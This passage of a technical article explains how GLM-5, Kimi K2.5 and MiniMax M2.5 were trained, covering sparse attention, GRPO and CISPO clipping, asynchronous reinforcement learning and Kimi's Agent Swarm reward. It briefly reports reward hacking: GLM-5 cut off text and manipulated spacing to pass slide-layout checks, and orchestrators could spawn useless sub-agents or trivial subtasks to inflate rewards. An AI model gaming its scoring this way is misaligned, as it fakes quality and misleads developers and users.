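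Zhipu trained GLM-5 with full attention through the end of mid-training, then added the indexers for sparse attention. It trained the indexers for 1,000 steps to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the same stage, but Zhipu found that 20 billion were enough.

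### Does sparse attention lose anything?

Zhipu calls the method "lossless by construction" because it discards no long-range connections. This is partly right. The indexer can select a token from anywhere in the text, unlike a method that looks only at the last few thousand tokens, and a token it passes over now remains available later. But if a useful token ranks 2,049th, attention in that layer cannot use it at that moment. The indexer has to learn how to rank tokens, and nothing in the design guarantees that it ranks them correctly.

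Zhipu compared base models that use full attention with ones that use sparse attention on four tests with 128,000 tokens of text. In two of the tests, the model has to find facts hidden in the text. In the other two, SQuAD and HotpotQA, it answers questions about written passages.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts, several questions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
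| Hidden facts, several answers | 95.5 | 97.0 | +1.5 |
| SQuAD | 79.7 | 86.0 | +6.3 |
| HotpotQA | 66.3 | 63.0 | −3.3 |

The sparse model lost 3.3 points on HotpotQA, which should not happen if the method is lossless. HotpotQA requires combining facts from different documents, so a missed token would probably do the most harm there. However, this is one result without a margin of error, and the gain on SQuAD is almost twice as large. Leaving tokens out might help by removing distractions, but the sparse model had also received extra training on long texts, so the table can't separate the effect of the attention method from that of the training.

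An experiment on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, is better evidence against the "by construction" claim. After Zhipu trained only the indexers, the model's score on RULER, a set of long-text tests, fell from 79.21 to 71.35 at 128,000 tokens. After Zhipu trained the whole model on another 150 billion tokens, the score was 0.35 points below the original. The construction was the same in both cases, so training must have made the difference.

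The losses after full training seem to be small. *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites outside tests in which DeepSeek's first model with sparse attention scored four points higher on long-text reasoning than the model it replaced. Zhipu also tried other ways of reducing computation. It limited half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model to nearby tokens, in a fixed alternating pattern, and the model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell by 30 points, even after retraining. A better choice of layers cut the loss to 5.7 points. DeepSeek's method looks much better than either, but the comparison is not exact because Zhipu tested it on a different model.

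### Learning from groups of attempts

After building the base model, Zhipu trained it to imitate good examples of conversation, reasoning and agent work. Some agent records contained mistakes, which Zhipu kept in the text but did not train the model to reproduce. This was so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. Zhipu then used reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks and finally for general conversation.

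The reasoning stage covered mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools. Zhipu selected problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, including American ones, could solve. An automatic judge marked each answer right or wrong.

To turn these marks into training, Zhipu used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt has a reward R, and its "advantage" measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

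Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here std(R) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Zhipu used groups of 32 attempts. Suppose 8 succeed, with a reward of 1, and 24 fail, with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the attempt's tokens. The difficulty of the problems matters so much because if all 32 attempts succeed or all 32 fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

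GRPO also measures how much the model has changed since it wrote an attempt. For each token, it calculates an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30 has a ratio of 1.5. Zhipu set limits of 0.8 and 1.28, so the method stops raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt once it has become 28% more likely, and stops lowering that of a token in a failed attempt once it has become 20% less likely. Zhipu reports that it used only fresh attempts in the reasoning stage, so these ratios should have stayed near 1 there, but they became more important in agent training.

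### When two copies of a model disagree

Reinforcement learning at this scale runs the model in two different programs. An inference engine generates the model's attempts at a task as fast as possible, and a training engine calculates how to adjust the parameters. Even with identical parameters, the two can give the same token different probabilities, because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert in the training engine, which then adjusts parameters that did not produce the text.

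Zhipu dealt with this by adapting a filter called IcePop. For each token, it divides the training engine's probability by the inference engine's:

ρ = p(training) / p(inference)

If ρ is between 0.5 and 2, the filter keeps the token and multiplies its effect on training by ρ. Otherwise, it ignores the token. For example, if the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the inference engine gives it 0.25, ρ is 0.4 and the filter drops the token. If the training engine had given it 0.20, ρ would be 0.8 and the token would count for 80% of its normal weight. ρ measures disagreement between two programs running the same version of the model, while GRPO's importance ratio measures change between versions.

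Sparse attention created another source of disagreement between the two engines. Their indexers can select different sets of 2,048 tokens, which leaves the rest of the model working from different information. This can happen because fast selection routines on graphics chips are often non-deterministic, so the same input can give slightly different results each time. For instance, they may break near-ties differently.

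Zhipu found that with such routines, performance dropped drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning and the model's output became much less varied. It switched to torch.topk, a standard function in the PyTorch software, which is slightly slower but always makes the same selection from the same scores. Zhipu also stopped training the indexers during reinforcement learning. It did not publish measurements of these effects, so outsiders can't tell how large they were or whether every fast routine would cause them.

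For expert selection, developers can avoid the problem by recording which experts the inference engine chose and making the training engine use the same ones. This is manageable with 8 experts per token. But recording 2,048 selected tokens for every token in each of GLM-5's nearly 80 layers would mean storing about 16 billion positions for a single attempt of 100,000 tokens, which Zhipu considered impractical.

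### Keeping the processors busy

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of rollouts, training waits until all of them are finished, and the updated model starts the next batch. This works well when rollouts take about the same time, but in agent tasks they don't. If 31 rollouts finish in ten minutes and one takes an hour, most of the processors sit idle for 50 minutes. *DORA* (2026) points out that the slowest rollouts are often the most valuable for training, so a developer can't just discard them.

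*Part II* (2025), a paper on a training system called ROLL Flash, explains that extra chips shorten the training calculations but barely shorten the wait for the longest rollout. This is because a model writes one token after another, and its speed depends mainly on how fast a chip can read the parameters from memory.

Zhipu made individual rollouts faster. It generated them using 8-bit numbers and processed long prompts on separate machines, so that this work would not interrupt rollouts already being generated. GLM-5 can also draft several tokens ahead and then check them together. In Zhipu's test, it accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

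The larger change was asynchronous training, in which one group of chips generates rollouts continuously while another trains the model. The training chips use rollouts as soon as enough have finished, so a slow one no longer holds up the others. After a set number of updates, the training chips send the new parameters to the chips generating rollouts. Zhipu's system could run more than 1,000 rollouts at once, drawing on over 10,000 software problems in nine programming languages, as well as command-line and web-search tasks.

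### Stale rollouts

The disadvantage is that the training data can be out of date. A long rollout may start under one version of the model and finish several versions later. Its result then reflects choices the current model might no longer make, and learning from them can make the model worse. Developers can limit how old a rollout may be, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a trade-off between letting in older data and bringing back some of the waiting. *DORA* proposes letting each rollout finish under the version that started it, which requires keeping several versions running.

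GRPO's importance ratio could correct for the age of the data, but calculating it requires the probability each token had when the model wrote it. Recalculating that probability would require storing every version of the model that contributed to a rollout. Zhipu instead records each token's probability as the model writes it and divides the current probability by the recorded one. It accepts some bias to avoid storing the old versions.

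Zhipu also changed how training handles extreme values of this ratio. GRPO's usual clipping works in only one direction for each kind of rollout. In a failed rollout, it stops training from pushing down a token that has already become much less likely, but it doesn't limit the correction for a token that has become more likely. If an old version of the model gave such a token a probability of 0.02 and the current model gives it 0.30, the ratio is 15 and the correction is 15 times as strong as usual. Zhipu's "double-sided" clipping ignores any token whose ratio is too high or too low, whether the rollout succeeded or failed.

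Recorded probabilities are useful only if the training engine uses exactly the same tokens as the inference engine, but the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. The model might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while a program that later splits the finished text might produce "unh" and "appy". The recorded probabilities would then not match the tokens used in training. Zhipu therefore built a gateway between the agents and the model that saves the original token IDs and passes them directly to training.

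Zhipu also discards an entire rollout if the model version that started it is too many updates behind the current one. It excludes rollouts that failed because the test environment crashed, since those failures don't reflect the quality of the model's work. If more than half of a group's rollouts are still valid, Zhipu fills the gaps with copies of the valid ones. Otherwise, it drops the group.

The GLM-5 report includes no experiment that isolates the effect of double-sided clipping. A later paper, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes one on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps. With double-sided clipping, training stayed stable and the model scored 93.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 84.2% for the standard version just before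 it collapsed. This is good evidence that the clipping works, although the model was much smaller than GLM-5 and the paper's two lead authors had interned at Zhipu and worked on GLM-5.

The same experiments suggest that GLM-5's use of groups was a weakness. A group can't enter training until its slowest rollout has finished, so the faster ones become stale while they wait. Hou and colleagues replaced the group with a single rollout per problem and compared its result with a second model's prediction of how well it should go. This raised the mathematics score to 97.3%, and Zhipu adopted the method for GLM-5.2. The chip company Nvidia has also moved away from groups. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses single rollouts and compares each result with others in the same batch, so it doesn't need a second model.

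### General training and distillation

The last reinforcement learning stage covered ordinary conversation, translation, writing and role-play, tasks that often have no single correct answer. Zhipu combined fixed rules with two kinds of AI judge because each has different faults. Rules are precise but cover little, while a model trained to give scores is efficient but easier to exploit. Zhipu also used human-written answers as examples of style because it found that training only on a model's own answers tends to make them wordy and formulaic.

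A model trained this way can learn to exploit the scoring system. When Zhipu separately trained GLM-5 to make better presentation slides, the model learned to cut off text that did not fit and to manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the layout measurements without improving the slides. Zhipu had to change the program that displayed and measured the slides.

Training in stages can also make a model forget earlier skills, so that it may get worse at mathematics as it improves at conversation. Zhipu's final step was therefore distillation from GLM-5's earlier checkpoints, the copies saved at the end of previous stages. The current model writes an answer, and the checkpoint trained for that kind of problem assigns a probability to each token. Zhipu replaced the advantage in GRPO with the logarithm of the ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the current model's. If the checkpoint gives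 a token 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69, and the token becomes more likely. If the checkpoint gives it 0.1 instead, the advantage is about −1.10, and the token becomes less likely.

Distillation gives the model feedback on every token, while a right-or-wrong mark gives one result for a whole attempt. Distillation also doesn't require comparing a group of answers to the same problem, so Zhipu could use one answer per problem and process 1,024 answers at a time.

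### How well GLM-5 handled long tasks

To test models on long programming jobs, Zhipu divided real code changes into series of smaller tasks, each building on the agent's previous work. GLM-5 completed 52.3% of the tasks, compared with 43.0% for GLM-4.7 and 61.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Zhipu attributes these results to accumulating errors, because a poor change in one step can break something several steps later.

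GLM-5 could accept 200,000 tokens of context, but Zhipu found that its accuracy in web-search tasks fell substantially when the context became very long, for example beyond 100,000 tokens. Deleting all but the five most recent tool results raised its score on one search test from 55.3% to 62.0%. Also clearing the whole tool history whenever the context passed 32,000 tokens raised the score to 75.9%.

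Zhipu became more critical of GLM-5 once it had a successor to promote. Zhipu's repository page groups GLM-5 with earlier models that make quick progress using familiar techniques and then stop improving, and says "Giving them more time doesn't help." *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, a company post from April, associates "agentic engineering", Zhipu's stated goal for GLM-5, with tasks of about 30 minutes. Zhipu's documentation for *GLM-5.1* advertises up to eight hours of work on one task, with the same 200,000-token context window as GLM-5. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 increased the window to 1 million tokens.

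## Kimi K2.5: joint training on text and images, and agents working in parallel

GLM-5 reads only text and works through a long task one step at a time. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released about two weeks earlier, also reads images and video and can split a task among copies of itself that work at the same time. Moonshot kept the language model's architecture from Kimi K2, a text-only model it released in July 2025, and most of what is new in K2.5 comes from further training.

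### Adding images to a text model

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text. To make K2.5, it took a copy saved near the end of that training and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

A language model handles each token as a list of numbers, so images must be converted to the same form. K2.5 does this with a vision encoder, a separate network of about 400 million parameters. The encoder divides an image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, which a small connecting network converts into the format the language model uses. For video, the encoder processes four consecutive frames together and averages the results, so a video four times as long fits in the same context window.

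Moonshot first attached the encoder to a much smaller language model, to save computing, and trained the encoder on about 1 trillion tokens of captioned images and videos. It then did the joint training on 15 trillion tokens, in pieces of up to about 4,000 tokens. A last stage of roughly 700 billion tokens used longer texts and videos and extended the context window to 262,000 tokens. The new data gave more weight to code than K2's and included web-page code paired with screenshots of the finished pages. These pairs probably explain much of K2.5's skill at turning a picture of a web page into working code.

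Images also complicate training because they vary widely in size. Usually, one group of chips handles all the images, and the other groups wait whenever a batch contains many large ones. Moonshot put a copy of the image encoder on every chip and spread the images evenly among them. It reports that training on mixed data then ran at 90% of the efficiency of training on text alone.

In the later stages of training, Moonshot also prepared the model to run with its parameters stored as 4-bit numbers, according to *Kimi K2.5: Still Worth It After Two Weeks?* (2026), a review on Hugging Face. Its files take up about 595 gigabytes, well under half as much space as GLM-5's, although K2.5 has 40% more parameters.

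### Early, middle or late

Developers have usually added images late in training and in high proportions, on the theory that a model should master language first. Moonshot tested this by training models on the same total amounts of text and images but introducing the images at different times. Images made up 10% of the tokens from the start, 20% from the halfway point, or 50% over the last fifth of training.

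| Images introduced | Vision knowledge | Vision reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The early start scored highest on everything except text reasoning, where it was 0.1 points behind the halfway start. Its lead over the late start was largest on vision reasoning (4.8 points) and smallest on text reasoning and code (less than a point each). Moonshot gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful. The learning curves also give some support for starting early. When images were added halfway or late, the models' text scores dropped and then recovered, while the early model's scores rose more steadily. Moonshot thinks suddenly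 adding images disrupted what the models had learned about language.

Moonshot did not train K2.5 with the method that did best in the experiment. It trained the language model on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text before adding any images, so the images came about halfway through the total training, as in the table's middle row. Moonshot calls K2.5 a native multimodal model and says it mixed text and images at a constant ratio "throughout the entire training process", but this can only be true of the second half. Reusing K2 presumably saved Moonshot the cost of starting again. The experiment suggests that K2.5 might have been slightly better at vision if it had been trained on images from the start.

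### Fine-tuning on text alone

After pre-training, K2.5 could describe images but could not use tools to examine them. Reinforcement learning can't easily teach this skill from scratch, because it needs some successful attempts to learn from. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the model first on examples of people or other models working with images. Good examples are scarce, and they tend to cover simple operations such as cropping and rotating.

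Moonshot used only text examples at this stage. In these, the model works on images by writing Python code, which is text. The finished K2.5 does the same when asked what share of a pie chart is green or blue. It writes a program that sorts the pixels by colour and counts them, and in Moonshot's example it gets 54.1%. To solve a picture of a maze, it converts the image to black and white and runs a standard path-finding algorithm.

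Moonshot reports that adding visual examples gave "much worse performance" on visual tasks with tools. It calls these experiments preliminary, publishes no scores for them, and suggests that its visual examples may not have been good enough, so the result is weak evidence against visual examples in general. It does show that text alone was enough to prepare K2.5 for reinforcement learning.

### Gains on text tests after visual training

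The fine-tuned model sometimes ignored images. Moonshot corrected this with reinforcement learning on tasks that require looking at the image, including counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems with diagrams. The reward for counting depends on how far the answer is from the right number, and the reward for locating an object depends on how much the model's box overlaps the correct one.

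Scores on text-only tests rose as well. K2.5 went from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It went from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, a test of long documents. Moonshot attributes these gains to practice at extracting information from images, which it says reduced the model's uncertainty on text questions that call for similar skills.

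These results are good evidence that visual training did not damage K2.5's language skills. They are weaker evidence that it improved them, because Moonshot does not compare K2.5 with a copy given the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text. The gains are also small, with the 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond equal to about four of its 198 questions.

Moonshot then trained on text and images together. It grouped tasks by skill, such as coding or reasoning, and mixed both kinds of input within each group. Like Zhipu, it compared attempts within groups and used double-sided clipping.

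### Agent Swarm

Moonshot's post *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces Agent Swarm, the second main feature of K2.5, to a woman who was writing a program to make Kimi research the stock market in several stages. She stopped at line one hundred because she realised she was "hand-coding a multi-agent system". Moonshot wanted the model to work out how to divide such tasks by itself. From the announcement, Willison interpreted Agent Swarm on the day of release as better use of tools over long sequences and training in how to break down tasks for several agents.

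In this mode, one copy of the model acts as the orchestrator. In addition to the usual search, browsing and programming tools, it has one tool for creating a sub-agent with a name and a written description of its role, and another for assigning the sub-agent a task. The sub-agent works in its own context window and sends back a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator can start many sub-agents at once, wait for their messages, and then either start more or write the answer.

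Moonshot demonstrated this on 24 hours of recordings of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, in 32 files. The orchestrator created 32 sub-agents and gave each a file to watch. The orchestrator then read their notes, created nine more sub-agents to cut clips from important scenes, and built a web page with a timeline of the whole game.

Other companies' agents could already divide up work, but their developers had generally not said whether they trained the models to do it. In a survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls K2.5 the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Zhang also points out that Moonshot has not disclosed enough about the data and settings for anyone to repeat the training.

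### Why the sub-agents are frozen

During this training, Moonshot adjusted only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed copies of the model from an earlier point in training.

Moonshot froze the sub-agents mainly because it is hard to tell from a final result which agents deserve credit for it. Suppose ten sub-agents each look up a figure, and one gets it wrong, which makes the final answer wrong. Training all ten on that result would discourage the nine that did their job. A correct answer has the same problem, since a sub-agent may have made a mistake that didn't affect it. With frozen sub-agents, training treats their messages as information the orchestrator has to judge, like web pages or the output of a program. Moonshot also wanted to keep training stable. If the sub-agents changed too, the orchestrator would have to keep relearning what it could safely delegate to them.

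Freezing the sub-agents removes only part of the credit problem. The orchestrator makes many decisions in one task, and its attempts don't show how the task would have gone without a particular sub-agent. Frozen sub-agents also cannot learn to work better together, which may help explain some of the faults that users later reported.

Moonshot saved compute by using small models as sub-agents at first and larger ones later. It also wrote tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the allowed number of steps, such as searching many independent sources or downloading a large number of files. It did not instruct the model to work in parallel.

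### The three-part reward

The orchestrator's reward for a solution is

r = λ₁ · r(parallel) + λ₂ · r(finish) + r(perf)

The last term, r(perf), measures how well the orchestrator completed the task. Moonshot found that an orchestrator trained with this term alone tended to do all the work itself, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that is still bad at delegating may score better by working alone, and if it then stops delegating, it can't learn to do it well. r(parallel) prevents this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.

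A model can exploit such a reward by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term r(finish) counters this by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the two extra terms count. Moonshot has not published their values, but suppose both start at 0.3. An orchestrator that works alone and succeeds half the time earns 0.5 on average. One that delegates clumsily might succeed only 30% of the time, but if it gets the full reward for parallel work and its sub-agents complete 80% of their subtasks, it earns 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.84. If its sub-agents completed none, it would earn only 0.6.

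Moonshot gradually reduced both weights to zero. The two orchestrators in the example would then receive rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, so delegating increases the reward only if the orchestrator has become good at it. Reducing the weights also limits a weakness in r(finish), which an orchestrator could raise by handing out trivial subtasks.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also needed a way to measure time. Counting every step would make delegation look expensive even when it was fast, so it counts critical steps, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. It divides a task into stages. In each stage *t*, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents, and the stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

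Critical steps = Σₜ (S(main, t) + maxᵢ S(sub i, t))

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 20 steps, and then uses one more step to write the answer. The first stage counts as 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps and the second as 1, which makes 22. The total number of steps is 1 + 10 + 12 + 20 + 1 = 44.

Dividing the same 42 steps evenly, at 14 per sub-agent, would reduce the critical steps to 16. Moonshot limited critical steps during training, so training favored an orchestrator that balanced the work. With the original uneven split, adding a fourth sub-agent that takes 15 steps would leave the critical steps at 22 but raise the total to 59. Critical steps therefore measure how long the user waits but give almost no information about the cost of the computing.

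### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. In BrowseComp, the model looks for facts that are hard to find on the web. In WideSearch, it compiles a large table of information, and its score combines the share of its entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found. The third is an in-house test of large-scale searching, downloading, reading and writing.

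| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp that Moonshot highlights can be achieved without agents working in parallel. The agent scored 60.6 when any search that outgrew its context window counted as a failure. It scored 74.9 when Moonshot let it discard its history at a set length and carry on. The swarm added 3.5 points to that, about a fifth of the headline gain, in a test that Moonshot ran only once. Clearing old tool results had helped GLM-5 in the same way.

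Moonshot itself describes the swarm as a form of context management, because each sub-agent fills its own context window and passes on only what matters. It also reports that the swarm reached higher accuracy than the history-clearing agent in far fewer critical steps. But models can score at this level without a swarm. Alibaba reported 78.6 for Qwen3.5 with the same history-clearing method, and MiniMax reported 76.3 for M2.5.

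The 6.3-point gain on WideSearch is more reliable because it is an average over four runs. The single agent again had no way to clear its history, so part of the gain may come from the extra room for context. The gain on Moonshot's in-house test is the second largest, after BrowseComp's, but it is the least informative because Moonshot designed the tasks to reward parallel work and outsiders cannot run them.

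The time savings are more impressive. On WideSearch, the swarm was 3 times as fast as the single agent at reaching a score of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. The advantage grew with difficulty because the single agent had to do more searches in sequence. Moonshot's launch post gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps, so it is unclear whether Moonshot timed the runs or converted steps into time. The post does not report the swarm's total tokens or cost for any of the tests.

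### A test by outsiders

Half a year later, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, with a moderate number. The researchers conclude that the number of sub-agents matters less than how well the orchestrator arranges the work so that agents don't repeat each other's searches or wait unnecessarily.

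K2.5's average score was 32.8, ninth of the ten, compared with 50.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 40.6 for Qwen3.5. It came second at finding the causes of software failures and at a treasure-hunt game in which agents have different roles. It did badly on wide web searches (12.1, against 38.7 for GPT-5.4) and on downloading batches of files (36.5 against 87.8), although Moonshot had trained it on both kinds of task.

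The test's setup differed from Moonshot's. Gao and colleagues used their own software, did not let orchestrators use tools themselves, and supplied other companies' small models as sub-agents, whereas K2.5 had learned to direct copies of itself. The results therefore don't refute Moonshot's figures, but they suggest that K2.5's skill at directing sub-agents depends heavily on the setting in which it learned to do so. They also raise the possibility that training did not fully remove the habit of creating too many sub-agents.

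### Verbosity and cost

Early users found the swarm useful for searching the web in parallel, according to the Hugging Face review. They had more trouble when the sub-agents' work had to be consistent. In one case, sub-agents filling in different rows of a spreadsheet each used slightly different definitions of the columns. Each sub-agent sees only its own instructions, so the orchestrator has to spell out any shared definitions in advance. Users also found it tedious to edit a swarm's results.

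Independent cost figures cover K2.5 as a single agent, since Moonshot initially offered the swarm as a trial version on its own website. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model generated 89 million tokens to complete the testing company's standard tests, compared with a median of 15 million for open models of similar size. At Moonshot's price of $3 per million output tokens, those 89 million tokens account for $267 of the $371 the tests cost.

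The comparison with the median makes K2.5 look worse than it should, because the median includes models that don't reason before answering. On the day of release, Artificial Analysis had called the model's token use "moderate". K2.5 used about 82 million reasoning tokens, compared with 95 million for Moonshot's previous reasoning model and 160 million for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Running all the tests on K2.5 cost less than a quarter as much as on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, but more than five times as much as on DeepSeek V3.2.

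Moonshot tried to make K2.5 more concise by alternating between two phases during reinforcement learning. In one phase, on problems the model already solved often enough, a correct answer earned a reward only if it stayed within a token budget based on the lengths of earlier correct answers to the same problem. The other phase removed this budget to preserve the model's ability to use long reasoning on hard problems. On an earlier Kimi model, this method cut output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, Moonshot's own figures show that K2.5 used between 1.4 and 2 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 3 Pro on seven reasoning tests.

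Programmers also noticed the verbosity. The review says K2.5 tended to write overcomplicated code at first and simplify it when asked. Some developers still reported finishing whole projects for about an eighth of what Claude Opus would have cost. Kilo Code, which makes a programming assistant, offered K2.5 free for a week and saw use pass 50 billion tokens a day. It concluded that the model's wordiness reduced the savings from input caching, which makes text the model has already processed cheaper to reuse. K2.5 was still cheap compared with the leading American models, but a buyer comparing prices per token would have overestimated the saving.

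### Later Kimi models

Moonshot used the same training method for the swarm in K2.6, the next version. K2.6 raised the limits from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The page lists the same speed-up as for K2.5, 3 to 4.5 times, so there is no sign that the larger swarm is faster. K2.6 also introduced a trial feature, Claw Groups, which lets the swarm work with people and with other companies' agents.

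Kimi K3, released in July, also handles images natively. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), its context window holds 1 million tokens, about four times as many as K2.5's. A single agent should therefore run out of context less often. On BrowseComp, K2.5's single agent trailed its swarm mainly because it ran out of context.

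## MiniMax M2.5: a smaller model sold on cost

MiniMax wanted M2.5 to be cheap enough for customers to leave running all day. The model has only about 10 billion active parameters and the same architecture as M2, which MiniMax released in late October 2025. It followed with an update, M2.1, on 23 December (MiniMax, 2025) and released M2.5 on 12 February. The press had expected the new version to be called M2.2 and to focus on what The Decoder called parallel programming.

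M2.5 kept its predecessor's design and changed mainly the reinforcement learning. The machine-learning blogger mlabonne (2026) describes it as an iterative improvement and cites Olive Song, a MiniMax engineer, as saying that its training took about two months. MiniMax must therefore have started training it around the time it released M2.1.

### Practice tasks

MiniMax reports that it trained M2.5 to code in more than 200,000 environments and over ten programming languages. Many of the tasks came from real bugs in public repositories. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax made more tasks from the same material by adding extra bugs to a program, merging neighbouring changes into one longer job, or asking the model to write a test that would expose a known fault. The AI researcher Raschka considers this pipeline a large part of how MiniMax made the model, according to his *MiniMax M2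 Technical Report Notes*.

An app built from scratch is harder to score because there are no existing tests for what it should do. MiniMax had another AI agent start each finished app, click its buttons and judge its appearance. MiniMax used the agent's scores to select good examples for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning.

MiniMax also turned most of its own employees' tasks and workspaces into training environments.

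### Forge

MiniMax trained M2.5 with an in-house system called Forge, which it described in *Forge* (2026), a technical post dated the day after the model's release. Forge was meant to solve a problem with harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and decides what stays in its context window. MiniMax found that the same model could perform very differently in different harnesses, and many customers use private ones that MiniMax cannot inspect.

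Forge puts a layer between the agent and the programs that run and train the model. The agent sends each model request to a gateway, which passes it on and returns the answer. A data store collects the requests and answers for training. The agent can delete old messages, summarise its history or start sub-agents, and Forge does not depend on how it does so. MiniMax connected hundreds of types of harness this way, including the coding agent OpenCode, which it treated as a black box.

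M2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, still depended on the harness, ranging from 76.1% in OpenCode to 80.2% in Claude Code. That range is fairly small, but MiniMax does not report how large it would have been without the varied training.

MiniMax also used Forge to train M2.5 with old tool results deleted from its history, so that the model could learn to keep the facts it would need later. Deleting these results had raised GLM-5's and K2.5's search scores, but a model trained without such deletions may handle them badly.

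### Merging shared beginnings

An agent normally sends its whole history with every request. If MiniMax treats each request and answer as a separate training example, an example will repeat nearly everything in the one before it, and a simple training program would process the repeated text every time.

Forge merges training examples that share a beginning into a tree, then processes the shared part once and each branch separately. MiniMax reports a speed-up of about 40 times, with exactly the same training result.

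A calculation shows that this is possible. Suppose an agent makes 79 requests and its history grows by 1,000 tokens each time. Processing each request separately covers 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 79,000 tokens, or 3.16 million. The tree contains 79,000 different tokens, 40 times fewer. If each of *k* requests adds the same number of tokens, the saving is a factor of (*k* + 1) / 2, so nine requests would give a factor of five.

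The 40-times figure is therefore probably closer to a best case than an average. The launch post and *Forge* give it without qualification, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, published in May, says "up to" 40 times. The figure also covers only the training calculations, not generating the rollouts, which often takes longer. When an agent only adds to its history, a developer could get much of the saving by training on the finished conversation as one long text. The tree is most useful when the agent rewrites its history or several rollouts branch from the same point.

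### Keeping hard tasks in the mix

Like Zhipu, MiniMax used asynchronous training, so its processors did not have to wait for every slow rollout. But a training program that takes rollouts in the order they finish gets mostly short, easy tasks at first and a cluster of hard ones later. MiniMax found that this made training unstable.

Its compromise limits how far ahead in the queue the training program can take rollouts. If 1,000 rollouts are in the queue, the program may take any finished one from the first 300, but not number 301, even if it is ready. This window moves forward only when the rollout at the front has been used. The method reduces waiting, but one very slow rollout at the front can still hold up training once the program has used the other 299.

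### CISPO

MiniMax adjusts the model with an algorithm called CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation). It introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on an earlier model, after finding that GRPO stopped its model from learning to reason at length. GRPO is the method Zhipu adapted for GLM-5.

MiniMax traced the problem to clipping. Words such as "Wait" and "However" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. They were rare in the base model's writing, so a small increase in their probability could produce a large importance ratio. A rise from 1% to 3%, for example, gives a ratio of 3. In a successful rollout, GRPO ignores any token whose ratio exceeds a set limit. MiniMax updated the model 16 times on each batch, and these words often exceeded the limit after the first update and contributed nothing to the other 15.

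CISPO limits the weight of such a token but keeps the token in training. The training program maximises

J = E[ (1 / Σᵢ|oᵢ|) · Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢₜ) · Aᵢₜ · log π(oᵢₜ) ]

r̂ᵢₜ = clip(rᵢₜ, 0, 1 + ε)

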